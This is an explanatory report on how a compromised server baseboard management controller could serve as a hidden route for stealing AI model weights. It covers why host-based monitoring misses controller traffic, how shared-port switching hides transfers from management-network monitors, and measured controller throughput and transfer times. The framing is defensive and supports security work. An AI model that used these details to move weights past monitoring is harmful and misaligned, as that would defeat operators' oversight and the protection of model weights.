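# Out-of-band server management networks as a hidden route for stealing AI model weights

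## What is a baseboard management controller, and why does it have its own network?

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when the server is off. Almost every server in a data centre has one. The controller is separate from the host, which consists of the server's main processors, memory, accelerators and operating system. Administrators usually reach the controller over a management network, which connects the controllers to the administrators' own machines. Operators use separate cables or network configuration to keep this network apart from the production network, which carries the host's ordinary traffic.

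Servers that run the most advanced AI models have these controllers too, and an attacker might use one to steal a model's weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Much of the security software that might detect someone copying them runs on the host. The controller has its own network connection, so an attacker who took over the controller could in principle send the weights out by a route that this software can't monitor. Whether this would work in practice depends on how fast the controller can send data, what its network connects to and who monitors it.

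### What the controller does

The *Redfish Specification* (2025), a hardware management standard from the industry body DMTF, defines a baseboard management controller (BMC) as, typically, an independent microprocessor or system-on-chip with its own firmware (the low-level software on a device's chips) that handles monitoring and management. In practice, it lets an administrator do remotely what would otherwise require a screen and keyboard at the server. Large data centres need this because they have thousands of servers and few people on the floor, and a server whose operating system has crashed cannot run the software that normally lets someone log in and repair it.

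An administrator can use the controller to switch the host on or off, reset it, see its screen and operate its keyboard and mouse. They can also open the host's serial console (a plain text connection), choose which disk the host starts from and install new firmware. The controller also reads temperature, fan speed and voltage sensors, and sends an alert when a reading goes outside its limits.

Suppose a server fails to start after a bad update. In a typical repair, an administrator in another city logs in to the controller, opens the remote console and reads the error message. She then attaches an installer image from her laptop, which the controller presents to the host as a USB drive. She restarts the host from that drive and watches the installation on the remote screen. The image may be several gigabytes, and all of it travels over the management network and through the controller, so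 controllers move large files as part of their normal work.

Manufacturers sell controllers under their own names, such as Dell's iDRAC and Hewlett Packard Enterprise's iLO. Other controllers run OpenBMC, an open-source version of Linux for management controllers.

### A second computer on standby power

The security researcher HD Moore calls the controller "an always-on server attached to your server" in the 2026 conference talk *Lights Out*. It has its own processor, memory, flash storage and user accounts. It usually runs its own copy of Linux, though HPE's iLO 4 runs a commercial real-time operating system.

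The controller runs on standby power. A server that is plugged in but switched off still draws a little electricity through a circuit called the auxiliary rail, which powers the controller's processor, memory and flash. The controller therefore starts as soon as the server has mains power, before any of the host's software runs. It keeps running after the host shuts down, and as Moore points out, only cutting the mains power stops it.

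This separation complicates the clean-up after an intrusion. Reinstalling the host's operating system changes the host's disks but leaves the controller's firmware, settings and accounts as they were, because they are stored on a different chip. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) describes the controllers' firmware as highly privileged and warns that intruders could use it to control a critical server remotely while bypassing traditional security tools. Neal Ziring, the technical director of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said that organisations frequently overlook defending these devices.

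### In-band and out-of-band management

In-band management goes through the host's own operating system and network connection, as when an administrator opens a remote command line on a running server. It is simple and cheap, but it fails when the host is off, has crashed or has lost its network connection. In a typical accident, an administrator makes a mistake in a server's network settings, loses the connection and has to travel to the machine to fix it.

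Out-of-band management goes through the controller and does not depend on the host's operating system. The first reason to give it a separate network is that a fault in the production network would otherwise cut administrators off from the tools they needed to fix it.

The second reason is security. One login to a controller gives control of the host's power, console and boot media, and management software lets a single administrator direct very large numbers of controllers at once. Operators therefore have good reason to put controllers where few people can reach them. NSA advises isolating controller connections on a virtual network, which switches keep separate by configuration, without separate cables. However, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2023), which issued guidance jointly with NSA, found that organisations often overlook network segmentation, along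 with strong credentials and firmware updates.

Some baseboard management controllers connect to the network through a dedicated port, which only the controller uses. Others use a shared port, sending and receiving through the host's network card, usually over a standard link called NC-SI (Network Controller Sideband Interface).

Two protocols carry most management commands. The Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), an Intel-led specification from 1998, defines messages for reading a server's sensors and logs and controlling its power without help from the operating system. Redfish, which DMTF first released in 2015, does the same work through HTTPS requests and replies in structured text. DMTF leaves the remote console and virtual boot media out of the Redfish standard because they do not suit this kind of web interface, so the protocols for those functions vary by vendor.

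Redfish is also expanding to cover AI hardware. According to the trade outlet btw.media, the version of its data model that DMTF published in April 2026 covers accelerators, liquid cooling and power equipment, though some products may not follow it yet.

### Weights, egress and host-based monitoring

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND focused on weights because they are the product of everything expensive about a model: computing power, training data and improvements in method. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

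A thief avoids that bill. RAND reasoned that someone needs only two other things to use stolen weights: computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture. It estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), and the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. The developer's restrictions and monitoring no longer apply to the copy. RAND counted at least one model, and arguably two, that ranked among the most capable of their time and had already leaked irreversibly.

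Exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of data from a network. Egress is a wider term for any traffic that leaves a defined boundary, such as a server, a management network or a whole site. An AI company's servers send answers to customers all day, so most egress is legitimate and theft is hard for defenders to pick out.

RAND noted that frontier models reach terabytes and expected them to grow, which should make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. But if nobody measures the outgoing traffic at a network boundary, several terabytes can cross it without raising an alarm.

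Much of the measuring is done by host-based monitoring, which is security software that runs on the host's operating system and reports which programs start, which files they open, and which network connections they make. Commercial products of this kind are so ordinary that RAND includes them in its lowest level of security. However, they rely on the host's operating system for their information, while the controller runs a different operating system and, as Moore puts it, no host agent runs on the controller.

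### RAND's five security levels

Each level on RAND's scale, from SL1 to SL5, describes how capable an attacker a system can withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions and the resources RAND assigned to each class of attacker. It renames the original levels "weight security levels" because it adds a parallel scale for research know-how.

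| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
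| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker. The definition of SL5 is more cautious and requires only that somebody could plausibly claim the system would thwart most operations in its class. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out draft requirements for it.

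The upper two levels matter most for management controllers, because a team of a hundred specialists with a year to work has the resources to examine every component connected to the target, while an amateur is unlikely to spend months on an obscure chip to reach a model's weights.

### What "covert" means, and what the route needs

In the sections that follow, traffic is "covert" if nobody happens to observe it. This differs from the term "covert channel" in computer security, which often means a signal hidden inside permitted traffic, such as a message encoded in the timing of ordinary packets. A controller that sends a large file across the management network does not disguise the transfer, and anyone counting the bytes on that link would notice it, so the transfer is covert only at a site where nobody counts them.

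Terabytes of weights crossing the management network are easier to detect than a message hidden in packet timings, which analysts may miss even with specialised methods. The network normally carries temperature readings and login sessions, so a person checking a traffic meter can spot the transfer.

For weights to leave by this route, four conditions have to hold together:

1. **A compromised controller.** The attacker can run software of their choosing on the controller, or can at least direct what it does.
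2. **Access from the controller to the weights.** A controller in a server that never holds the weights is no direct use for stealing them. NSA warns that intruders could use a controller to manipulate data on any attached storage, so some access is plausible. Reaching a disk is still a weaker thing than obtaining usable weights, because the files may be encrypted: RAND includes encryption of stored weights from SL1 upwards, and from SL2 it expects a dedicated system to guard the keys.
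3. **Enough speed.** The controller is a small computer built for maintenance, and the weights run to terabytes. A transfer that takes years is little use to a thief, and even one that takes weeks gives defenders many chances to notice it.
4. **An unwatched way out.** The management network has to connect, directly or through other systems, to somewhere the attacker can collect the data, and nobody along that path may be observing the traffic or limiting its volume.

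A defender who reliably prevents any one of these conditions closes the route. The following sections assume the first condition is met and examine the other three. Attackers have compromised controllers before, and an operation on the scale of SL4 or SL5 could probably do so again.

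## Why can software on the server not see the controller's traffic?

When a program on the host sends data, the host's operating system passes the packets to a driver, the software that operates the network card. Host-based monitoring records these steps, but packets from the baseboard management controller skip them. The controller's own operating system creates the packets and sends them through either the controller's own port or the host's network card, bypassing the driver.

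The packet still travels over a cable to a switch, so network equipment can count it. How easily anyone can tell the controller's packets from the host's depends on whether the server uses a dedicated or shared port.

### A packet leaving by a dedicated port

Suppose a fan fails and the controller sends an alert to the administrators' monitoring system. On a server with a dedicated port, the controller has its own Ethernet transceiver, the circuit that turns data into signals on a cable. The controller's software puts the alert in a packet and labels it with the controller's own IP address and hardware (MAC) address, which identifies its network interface to neighbours on the local network. The packet goes through the transceiver and along the cable to a management switch, which forwards it to the monitoring system.

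The controller sends the alert without using the host's processors, memory, operating system or network card, and sends it the same way when the host is off. An agent that inspected every packet passing through the host's network card would therefore miss the alert.

Moore describes this arrangement as two cables, two switch ports and two policies, and says that network diagrams assume it. It is also the default on Dell's servers. Dell's buyer's guide to management options, *Help Me Choose*, recommends the dedicated port as the best practice for security.

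Even with a dedicated port, the controller can share a network with the host. An administrator can plug the port's cable into any switch, and Dell lets the controller take an IP address from the same subnet (block of addresses) as the host.

### A packet leaving by a shared port

A shared port saves a cable and a switch port on every server, which is a large saving in a data centre with thousands of servers. Oracle's *Sideband Network Management Connection* lists the benefit as not needing separate connections for host and management traffic. It also warns that sharing may slow the management connection and may send management traffic over an untrusted network.

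In this arrangement the controller has no transceiver of its own, so it uses the host's network card, which it reaches over NC-SI. DMTF's *Network Controller Sideband Interface (NC-SI) Specification* (2023) defines the electrical connections, message formats and rules for this link. One controller can connect directly to up to four network cards.

The fan alert now takes a different route:

1. The controller's software builds the packet with the controller's own addresses, as before.
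2. The controller sends the packet across NC-SI to the host's network card.
3. The card checks that the packet is meant for the outside network and carries a source address that the card has on file for the controller.
4. The card transmits the packet from the same socket that it uses for the host's traffic.
5. The packet travels along the production cable to the production switch.

The host's operating system is not involved at any step. In effect, the card has one entrance for the host and another for the controller, and it merges their traffic on the way to the cable. The host's driver works only at the host's entrance. DMTF intends NC-SI to operate independently of the host's use of the card, and the specification does not require the link to be visible from the host's side. From outside the server, the controller should look like any standard Ethernet device.

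The controller can get more information about the host than the host can get about the controller. For example, the card can notify the controller when the host's network driver starts or stops. The specification also supports controller traffic on cards for InfiniBand, a fast type of network that many AI clusters use to connect their servers.

NVIDIA's *NC-SI Interface* describes how this works on a reference platform for BlueField, a network card with its own processors. The controller has its own hardware address, stored in a memory chip, and an IP address that the operator can configure. It can obtain an IP address automatically over NC-SI only while the card's external ports are up.

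The controller on this platform also has a separate management port, and NVIDIA advises operators to put the two connections on different subnets. An operator who traces only the management cable may therefore miss the controller's other connection to the network.

### How the network card sorts packets

NC-SI carries control packets and pass-through packets. Control packets travel between the controller and the network card, for example to check whether the card's link is working. Pass-through packets travel between the controller and the outside network, and carry everything an administrator would recognise as management traffic, such as alerts, login sessions and disk images.

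The card distinguishes control packets from pass-through packets by their EtherType, a two-byte field near the start of an Ethernet packet that identifies the kind of data inside. According to NVIDIA, control packets have the EtherType 0x88F8, and the card does not forward them to its external ports. It treats packets with any other EtherType as pass-through traffic. Any data that the controller sends out through the card therefore has to travel in pass-through packets, which a network monitor can record.

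DMTF allows an outgoing pass-through packet only if its source hardware address matches one of the addresses configured for the controller and transmission to the network is switched on. Transmission is off when the card first starts and after a reset of the NC-SI connection, so the controller can't send anything until the card is configured.

The controller gives the network card the list of addresses and switches transmission on, and it does not need the host's permission for either. These settings keep traffic in order and prevent accidents, but they would not restrain a compromised controller.

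Incoming traffic needs more sorting because packets for both the server and the controller arrive at the same socket. The card compares each packet's destination with the controller's hardware address and sends matching packets to the controller over NC-SI. It has separate filters for broadcast packets, which go to every device on the local network, and multicast packets, which go to a group of devices. The controller needs some of these, for instance to obtain an IP address, but many on a busy network are of no use to it.

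The card can also filter packets by virtual network, or VLAN. A tag in each packet can identify its VLAN. If the controller turns on this filter, the card can withhold packets whose tag does not match.

Dell relies on VLANs to separate the controller's traffic from the host's on a shared port, but both still travel on the same cable. DMTF's VLAN filters apply to incoming packets, so the switch has to enforce the separation for outgoing ones.

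### What each observer can record

The controller's traffic bypasses monitoring on the host, but not monitoring on the network that carries it. Official guidance can seem to contradict this. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* reports that the two agencies list endpoint detection and response software, the usual kind of host agent, among the tools that are ineffective at mitigating a compromised controller. The list also includes intrusion detection systems, many of which sit on the network.

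A network sensor cannot repair a compromised controller's firmware or remove the intruder, but it can still count the packets the controller sends past it.

A host agent also has some view of the controller. The agencies note that some modern endpoint tools can capture the controller's firmware for inspection, which may reveal tampering. Moore also points out that servers with either port arrangement have an internal network link between host and controller. Packets on that link do pass through the host's operating system. If a program on the host sent model weights to the controller over this link, an agent could record that transfer, but not the controller's later transmission to the outside.

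Host software can read the network card's counters, and some of them count more than the host's own traffic. The standard count of transmitted packets, however, leaves out the controller's traffic. The Linux kernel documentation's *Interface statistics* defines transmitted packets, for a physical card, as those the host successfully passed to the card, and the controller's packets never go through the host.

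Counters deeper in the card may include the controller's packets. According to Linux kernel documentation, some cards that serve several hosts or virtual machines count events at the network port, without separating the systems behind it. Intel (2011) describes a counter on an older network chip, the 82575EB, whose total includes management packets arriving over SMBus, a simple link that some controllers use instead of NC-SI. Another Intel *Software Developer's Manual* describes a separate counter for management packets the card has transmitted.

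Host software can read counts of management packets on at least some cards. In 2011 Carolyn Wyborny changed a Linux driver for Intel cards to report how many packets the host and the controller exchanged through the card. The driver already reported how many management packets the card had sent. An agent that read these counts could notice a sudden rise, but it would not learn what the packets contained or where they went.

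This evidence comes from old hardware, and much of it concerns SMBus, so it is a weak guide to current AI servers. *Ethtool counters*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists counters for NVIDIA cards at several points, from the driver's software to the physical port. To use one to monitor a controller, an operator would first have to send a known amount of controller traffic and check which counters changed. DMTF also defines statistics for pass-through traffic, but the card reports them to the controller, so an operator who suspects the controller cannot rely on them.

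The table compares what each observer could record of the traffic that a controller sends to the outside network.

| Observer | Dedicated port | Shared port |
|---|---|---|
| Host agent | Nothing | No packets; at most, totals from the card's counters |
| Network card counters | Nothing, because the packets never reach the card | Standard host counts omit the packets; some cards have other counters that include them, without contents or destinations |
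| Switch port | Every packet, on a port that carries only the controller's traffic | Every packet, mixed with the host's traffic; hardware addresses help to separate the two |
| Site firewall | Any packet that crosses the firewall, usually from a management address | Any packet that crosses the firewall, possibly from the same address range as the hosts |

Each observer could record at most this much, and many sites collect less. A switch typically keeps a running total of the bytes through each port, but someone has to read the total and know what is normal. Separating traffic by address takes more detailed records. A site firewall covers only the traffic routed through it, so it misses a transfer between two machines on the same management network. Encryption would hide the contents of a transfer from the switch and the firewall, but not its size or immediate destination.

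### Why a shared port is harder to defend

If the controller has a dedicated port, the switch's byte count for that port measures only the controller's traffic. Large routine transfers, such as disk images, mostly go to the controller, so a long, heavy flow from it would stand out even in a simple graph of the port's traffic.

On a shared port, the switch's count also includes everything the host sends. The controller's share may be tiny. On NVIDIA's platform, the NC-SI link has a thousandth of the capacity of the external port, so even a controller sending at full speed would barely change the total. A defender could in principle isolate the controller's traffic by subtracting the host's own count of what it sent from the switch's count. But the result would be a small difference between two large numbers, and slight mismatches in how the two devices count could be just as big. Records that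 separate traffic by address are more practical.

Access rules raise a similar problem. A switch port can have an access control list, which specifies what traffic may pass. Moore points out that a shared port has one list, written for the server. An AI company's server may need to send large amounts of data to many destinations, and a list that allows this can let the controller behind the same port do the same. A list for a dedicated port can be much stricter, because a controller has legitimate reasons to contact only a few machines.

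On a shared port, an administrator can write separate rules for the controller's address or VLAN, but only if they know the controller is there. Rules based on subnets may not distinguish between the server and the controller. On NVIDIA's platform, the controller's NC-SI connection is on the same subnet as the network card's first active port, so a firewall rule for that subnet applies to both.

Rogers warns in *Network Security* that sharing a port can also let the host reach the management network.

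Another difficulty is that a controller can switch between the two arrangements without anyone moving a cable. The same controller chips support both, and the motherboard's designer decides which connections a board has. The vendor's diagram of the ASPEED AST2500, a chip that Moore examined, shows one connection for a dedicated port and another for NC-SI. If a board has both, a software setting selects between them.

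Dell states that an administrator can change this setting. On Oracle's servers, the administrator changes one value from the management port to one of the server's data ports. Moore found that the change requires administrator rights on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco controllers, but only the lower "operator" level on Huawei's. Some controllers also have an optional failover setting, which moves their traffic to another port when a link fails.

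The wiring diagram can therefore be wrong even if every cable is where it should be. Suppose a management switch breaks and a technician moves a rack of controllers to their shared ports to keep them reachable. The switch is replaced the next day, but nobody changes the setting back. The diagram still shows the controllers on the management network, but their packets now leave through the production switch, under rules written for the hosts. The monitor on the management network records almost no traffic from the controllers, which can be mistaken for inactivity.

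Moore (2026) argues in *Mind the Gap* that network maps show the intended state and "almost never reality", even when software generates them from device configurations. This is a practitioner's generalisation with no measured error rate behind it, but port modes are a plausible example. Each controller stores its own port mode, so a map built only from the switches' configuration would not include it.

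An attacker who has taken over a controller may also have the rights to change its mode, so the mode it reports is weak evidence. An empty management socket is also weak evidence, since the controller may be using the host's port. Industrial Cyber reports that CISA and NSA advise organisations to treat an unused controller as if someone might one day activate it.

The production switch offers more independent evidence. Switches keep a list of the hardware addresses that have recently sent traffic to each port, and a controller in shared mode normally adds its own address to the host's. Virtual machines can add addresses too, so the defender needs an inventory of the controllers' addresses to compare with the list. Dell offers a service that supplies the controller and host addresses before a server is delivered.

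## How fast can a management controller send data?

Data leaving a server through its baseboard management controller crosses a link from the host to the controller, passes through the controller's processor and memory, and goes out over the controller's network connection. The slowest of these three stages sets the rate. If the link can carry 4,000 megabits per second (Mbps), the processor 400 and the network connection 100, the data leaves at 100 Mbps.

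On a shared port, the slowest stage is usually the NC-SI link, which runs at 100 Mbps. On a dedicated port, the slowest stage is more often the controller's processor, and the rate is probably several hundred Mbps. That rate is an estimate, because no one seems to have published measurements of the newest controllers on a dedicated port.

Network speeds are measured in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, and a byte is eight bits. A 100 Mbps connection therefore moves 12.5 megabytes per second.

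### Intel's tests on a shared port

Intel's *NC-SI Overview and Performance* (2013) reports tests of the NC-SI link. Patrick Kutch, an Intel engineer, ran them after customers complained that their controllers were slow to receive disk images. The link could carry 100 Mbps in each direction at once.

Intel routinely tested the link with a full-size machine with a Xeon server processor at each end, using one in place of the controller. These machines sustained nearly 100 Mbps, so the link could deliver its rated speed.

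Kutch then tested the real controllers in two servers released in 2012. The servers were identical except for their network cards, one from Intel and one from a competitor. Each controller sent data for 60 seconds to a Linux machine and then to a Windows machine, while the test software recorded the rate every second. The four averages ranged from 68.6 to 74.0 Mbps, and the one-second readings ranged from 34.6 to 82.8 Mbps.

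Kutch attributed the shortfall to the controller's small processor, which its makers had not designed for network performance. He inferred this from the tests with full-size machines and did not report how busy the processor was. The inference is reasonable, because the same kind of link had run at nearly full speed with stronger processors.

The controllers received data far less reliably, at about 64 Mbps from the Linux machine but less than 8 Mbps from the Windows machine. Kutch found that the controller advertised room for at least ten times as much data as the network card could hold, so the card dropped packets. Smaller limits in the controller's software raised the Windows figure to about 65 Mbps but cut the controllers' sending rate to between 60 and 63 Mbps.

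These results come from hardware that is now about 14 years old. Kutch also ran the tests on a busy production network, where identical runs could differ by as much as 5 Mbps, so the sending speed can only be given as about 70 Mbps.

### Newer controllers on a shared port

Later controllers come closer to the link's maximum speed. Herrenschmidt (2017), in *[PATCH] net/ftgmac100* presented a rewritten Linux driver for the network hardware in controllers made by ASPEED. He measured more than 90 Mbps over NC-SI, which he described as close to the peak.

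Stanley (2022), in *Disable hardware checksum on AST2600*, measured about 92 Mbps on a more recent ASPEED chip. He was testing a workaround for a fault that made the chip send wrong checksums, which receivers use to detect damaged packets. The workaround made the processor calculate the checksums instead, and the rate fell only to 90 Mbps. Stanley did not state which way the data was flowing, but the workaround affects only outgoing packets, so he was probably measuring the controller's sending rate.

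The fault was first noticed because transfers between distant networks were slow. Most of the measurements in this section come from short, local connections. A transfer across a continent could be slower because each lost or damaged packet takes longer to replace.

The NC-SI link has not become faster along with the network cards it connects to. On NVIDIA's BlueField platform, for example, the external ports run at 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), a thousand times as fast as the 100 Mbps NC-SI link. NVIDIA still publishes these figures, though they describe an older generation of the card.

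On a shared port, the controller's processor probably limited the speed in Intel's tests, but the link almost certainly limits it on the chip that Stanley tested. A newer controller behind the same link would gain at most a few Mbps.

### The chips in recent servers

ASPEED's controllers are in a large share of the world's servers. The hardware review site ServeTheHome says in *Aspeed AST2600 Launched as Your Next-Gen BMC* that any server its readers own probably contains at least one ASPEED chip. The three relevant generations are the AST2500, the AST2600 and the AST2700.

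Most servers bought in the past few years probably use the AST2600. Supermicro uses it in its X12, X13 and X14 server generations, and used the AST2500 in the X11. ASPEED (2024) announced the AST2700, with mass production expected in 2025. In *This is the ASPEED AST2700 Next-Gen BMC* (2025), ServeTheHome expected the chip to appear mainly in the server generation that uses PCIe Gen6, a faster version of the standard link between components on a motherboard.

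| | AST2500 | AST2600 | AST2700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | July 2015 | July 2019 | Samples in early 2024 |
| Main processor | One ARM11 core at 800 MHz | Two Cortex-A7 cores | Four Cortex-A35 cores |
| Memory | 1G of DDR4 in Supermicro's servers | 2G or 4G of DDR4 in Supermicro's servers | Supports DDR5 |
| Network interfaces on the chip | Gigabit Ethernet | Four, gigabit Ethernet | Three, gigabit Ethernet |

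The launch dates for the two older chips come from ASPEED's product list. The AST2700's network interfaces appear in a set of Linux changes by an ASPEED engineer, Chou (2024), in *[net-next 0/3] Add Aspeed G7 FTGMAC100 support*.

The processors have improved much more than the network interfaces. ASPEED's chips went from one core to four over these generations, but the ports still run at one gigabit per second (1,000 Mbps). A chip with several interfaces could in principle send data through more than one, but when the AST2600 came out, ServeTheHome had not seen a server that used more than one out-of-band network port.

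AI servers follow the same pattern. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* describes a reference design for its GB300 NVL72 rack in which each of the 18 compute trays has a BlueField-3 card with its own management controller. The controller connects mainly through a 1 Gbps out-of-band port, while the card handles up to 400 Gbps of ordinary traffic. Each rack also has two switches for management traffic.

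### Measured speeds on a gigabit port

A gigabit port is ten times as fast as NC-SI, but a controller may not be able to use its full speed. Herrenschmidt measured more than 360 Mbps from an AST2500 on a gigabit connection with his rewritten driver. The old driver reached about 80 Mbps on the same chip. He said ASPEED's processor cores were very slow, so he had reduced the driver's work per packet.

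Le Goater (2017), in the same *[PATCH] net/ftgmac100* discussion, at first got only 76 Mbps from the new driver, with debugging options switched on in his copy of Linux. With most of them off, the rate rose to nearly 400 Mbps. Herrenschmidt reported about 200 Mbps for the older AST2400.

These tests have two weaknesses as evidence of how fast a controller can send data. Le Goater measured how fast the controller received data, and Herrenschmidt did not state the direction. Both used the AST2500 on an evaluation board, a bare board for developers, where the controller had none of its usual management work to do.

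Software alone made a fivefold difference in speed on this chip. A defender who measures 80 Mbps from a controller with the manufacturer's firmware can't treat that as the hardware's limit, because an intruder who can replace the software may be able to send data faster.

The closest substitute for a measurement of the AST2600 comes from boards with the same type of core. Microchip's *Network Metrics* lists maximum receive rates of 488 and 521 Mbps for the company's two SAMA7 development boards, each of which has a single Cortex-A7 core. The AST2600 has two of these cores, so about 500 Mbps is plausible for it, although Microchip's boards have different network hardware and drivers.

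The port sets the upper limit. A single gigabit port can carry about 940 Mbps of data, because packet headers and the gaps between packets take up the rest. The AST2700 has the best chance of approaching that limit, since it has twice as many cores as the AST2600 and a newer core design.

### What encryption costs

Management sessions normally run over encrypted connections such as HTTPS, so a controller often has to encrypt what it sends. On a small processor, encrypting the data can take longer than sending it.

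ASPEED's *OpenSSL ast_crypto_engine Usage Guide* includes a speed test of AES, the most widely used cipher, with a 128-bit key. The processor alone encrypted about 31 megabytes per second (250 Mbps). The dedicated encryption circuit in ASPEED's chips reached 118 megabytes per second (about 940 Mbps) on 16-kilobyte blocks.

The circuit was slower than the processor on small blocks, probably because handing over each block takes a fixed amount of time. At 16 bytes per block, the circuit handled 0.4 megabytes per second, compared with 23 for the processor. The guide does not name the chip that ASPEED tested, so these figures are only rough estimates for any particular chip model.

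The choice of cipher affects speed about as much as the hardware does. *Adiantum* (Crowley and Biggers, 2018) describes an encryption method designed at Google for cheap processors without built-in AES instructions. On a Cortex-A7, the type of core in the AST2600, the method took 10.6 processor cycles to decrypt each byte, or about 750 Mbps per core at an assumed clock speed of 1 GHz. A common form of AES with a 256-bit key was more than five times slower, or below about 150 Mbps. Adiantum is meant for stored data, not network connections, but it shows that a slow result for AES is not an upper limit for all encryption.

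The slowest-stage rule needs an adjustment here, because encryption and sending may share a processor. Suppose a single core could send 400 Mbps or encrypt 250 Mbps if it did only one of the two. It has to do both for every bit, so the times add up and the rate drops to about 150 Mbps. With two cores, one could encrypt while the other sends, and the rate would be closer to 250 Mbps. If the encryption circuit worked well, sending would again be the limit.

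Encryption may barely slow the AST2700. According to the benchmark page *ARMv8 Crypto Extensions*, a Cortex-A35 core with AES instructions encrypts about 217 megabytes per second for each gigahertz of clock speed. At 1 GHz that is about 1,700 Mbps, more than a gigabit port can carry. Arm lets chip makers leave these instructions out of the core, so the figure applies to the AST2700 only if ASPEED included them.

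On a shared port, encryption hardly matters. Even 150 Mbps is more than NC-SI can carry.

### Why the weights would have to stream through

A controller cannot collect a frontier model's weights and send them later, because it cannot store terabytes of data. Supermicro lists the memory in its newest AST2600 servers as "4G", without specifying gigabytes or gigabits. VGA Museum's *ASPEED AST2600* (2023), a hobbyist's reference page, gives the chip's maximum as 2 gigabytes, which suggests that Supermicro means 4 gigabits, or half a gigabyte. Even 4 gigabytes would hold only 1/250 of a one-terabyte file, and the controller needs some of its memory for its own software.

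The flash chips that store a controller's firmware are usually smaller still, at tens or hundreds of megabytes. That may change, because ASPEED's *Server Management* lists support in the AST2700 for UFS, a type of storage that can hold hundreds of gigabytes in phones. But a server designer would have to choose to install that much storage, and a controller has little everyday use for it.

The controller would therefore have to stream the data by repeatedly fetching a piece, sending it and discarding it. Its memory can cover only short interruptions. At the speed of an NC-SI link, four gigabytes would last about six minutes and half a gigabyte about 45 seconds.

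The controller needs access to the weights and a working network connection throughout the transfer. If a defender cuts off either one partway through, the thief keeps only the data already sent.

### The links between host and controller

A controller has several connections to its host, and their speeds differ widely. Arm's server management standard, *Server Base Manageability Requirements* (2024), covers connections over PCIe and USB. Supermicro's specifications add eSPI, a simple link for low-speed components, and I2C/SMBus, which controllers use for sensors and similar parts.

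The capacities below are the general limits of each type of link, before most of the losses that occur in practice.

| Link | Approximate capacity | Could it slow a shared port? | Could it slow a dedicated gigabit port? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2C/SMBus | About 1 Mbps or less in typical use | Yes | Yes |
| eSPI | Up to 264 Mbps | No | Yes |
| USB 2.0 | 480 Mbps | No | Yes |
| PCIe Gen2, one lane | 4,000 Mbps | No | No |
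| PCIe Gen4, one lane | 15,800 Mbps | No | No |

The AST2600 connects to the host over a single lane of PCIe Gen2, according to the hobbyist source VGA Museum. That is consistent with Supermicro's listing of PCIe Gen2 for the AST2500. For the AST2700, ASPEED lists PCIe Gen4 and USB 3.2, whose slowest mode runs at 5,000 Mbps.

PCIe could carry data to the controller at several times the speed of a gigabit port, but the host's settings and hardware protections determine whether the controller can reach the weights through it. If those protections left only eSPI or USB 2.0 available, the internal link could become the slowest stage of a transfer through a dedicated port. On a shared port, NC-SI would still be slower than either of those links.

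Fetching data from the host also uses some of the controller's processor time and memory bandwidth. The network tests don't measure this, because test programs such as Kutch's send meaningless data that the controller generates itself. A controller that had to fetch every byte from the host could send data more slowly than the tests suggest.

### A range for current hardware

Each estimate below is for one controller sending continuously, with access to the data over PCIe.

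| Connection | Probable rate | Slowest stage | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared port, 2012 servers | About 70 Mbps | Processor | Intel's measurements of controllers sending |
| Shared port, AST2500 or AST2600 | About 90 Mbps | NC-SI link | Measurements by Herrenschmidt and Stanley |
| Dedicated port, AST2500 | Up to about 400 Mbps | Processor | Measurements on evaluation boards, at least one of them receiving |
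| Dedicated port, AST2600 | 400 to 940 Mbps, perhaps about 500 | Processor | Estimate from the AST2500 and Microchip's boards |
| Dedicated port, AST2700 | Up to about 940 Mbps | Processor or port | Estimate from the chip's specifications |

The low end of the range for the AST2600 is its predecessor's speed, on the assumption that the newer chip is at least as fast. The high end is the port's full speed, on the assumption that the chip can reach it. If the processor alone encrypts the data, the rate could fall to between 150 and 250 Mbps.

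The shared-port figures are much more reliable than the dedicated-port estimates, because they rest on measurements of the link itself and the link has a fixed limit. An operator could measure the dedicated-port speed by running a standard network speed test between one of its controllers and a machine on the management network. Until someone does, a cautious defender should assume that a controller with a dedicated port can send at the full gigabit rate.

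## How long would it take to send a frontier model's weights?

At these speeds, one controller could send a terabyte (TB) in about a day through a shared port, or in roughly two to six hours through a dedicated one. The weights of the largest AI models probably take up between one and ten terabytes, so sending a full copy continuously would take from a few hours to about ten days. If the controller never exceeded the rate of ordinary management requests, it would take years.

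### How large the weights are

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) multiplied by the size of each one. Developers commonly train models at 16 bits per parameter and often run the finished model at 8 or 4. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide a check on this arithmetic. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025. *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (Willison, 2025) gives the download size as 958.52 GB, or just under one byte per parameter. *Kimi K2 Thinking* (Willison, 2025) reports that a later version had the same number of parameters but used 4 bits for its weights. That should roughly halve the size.

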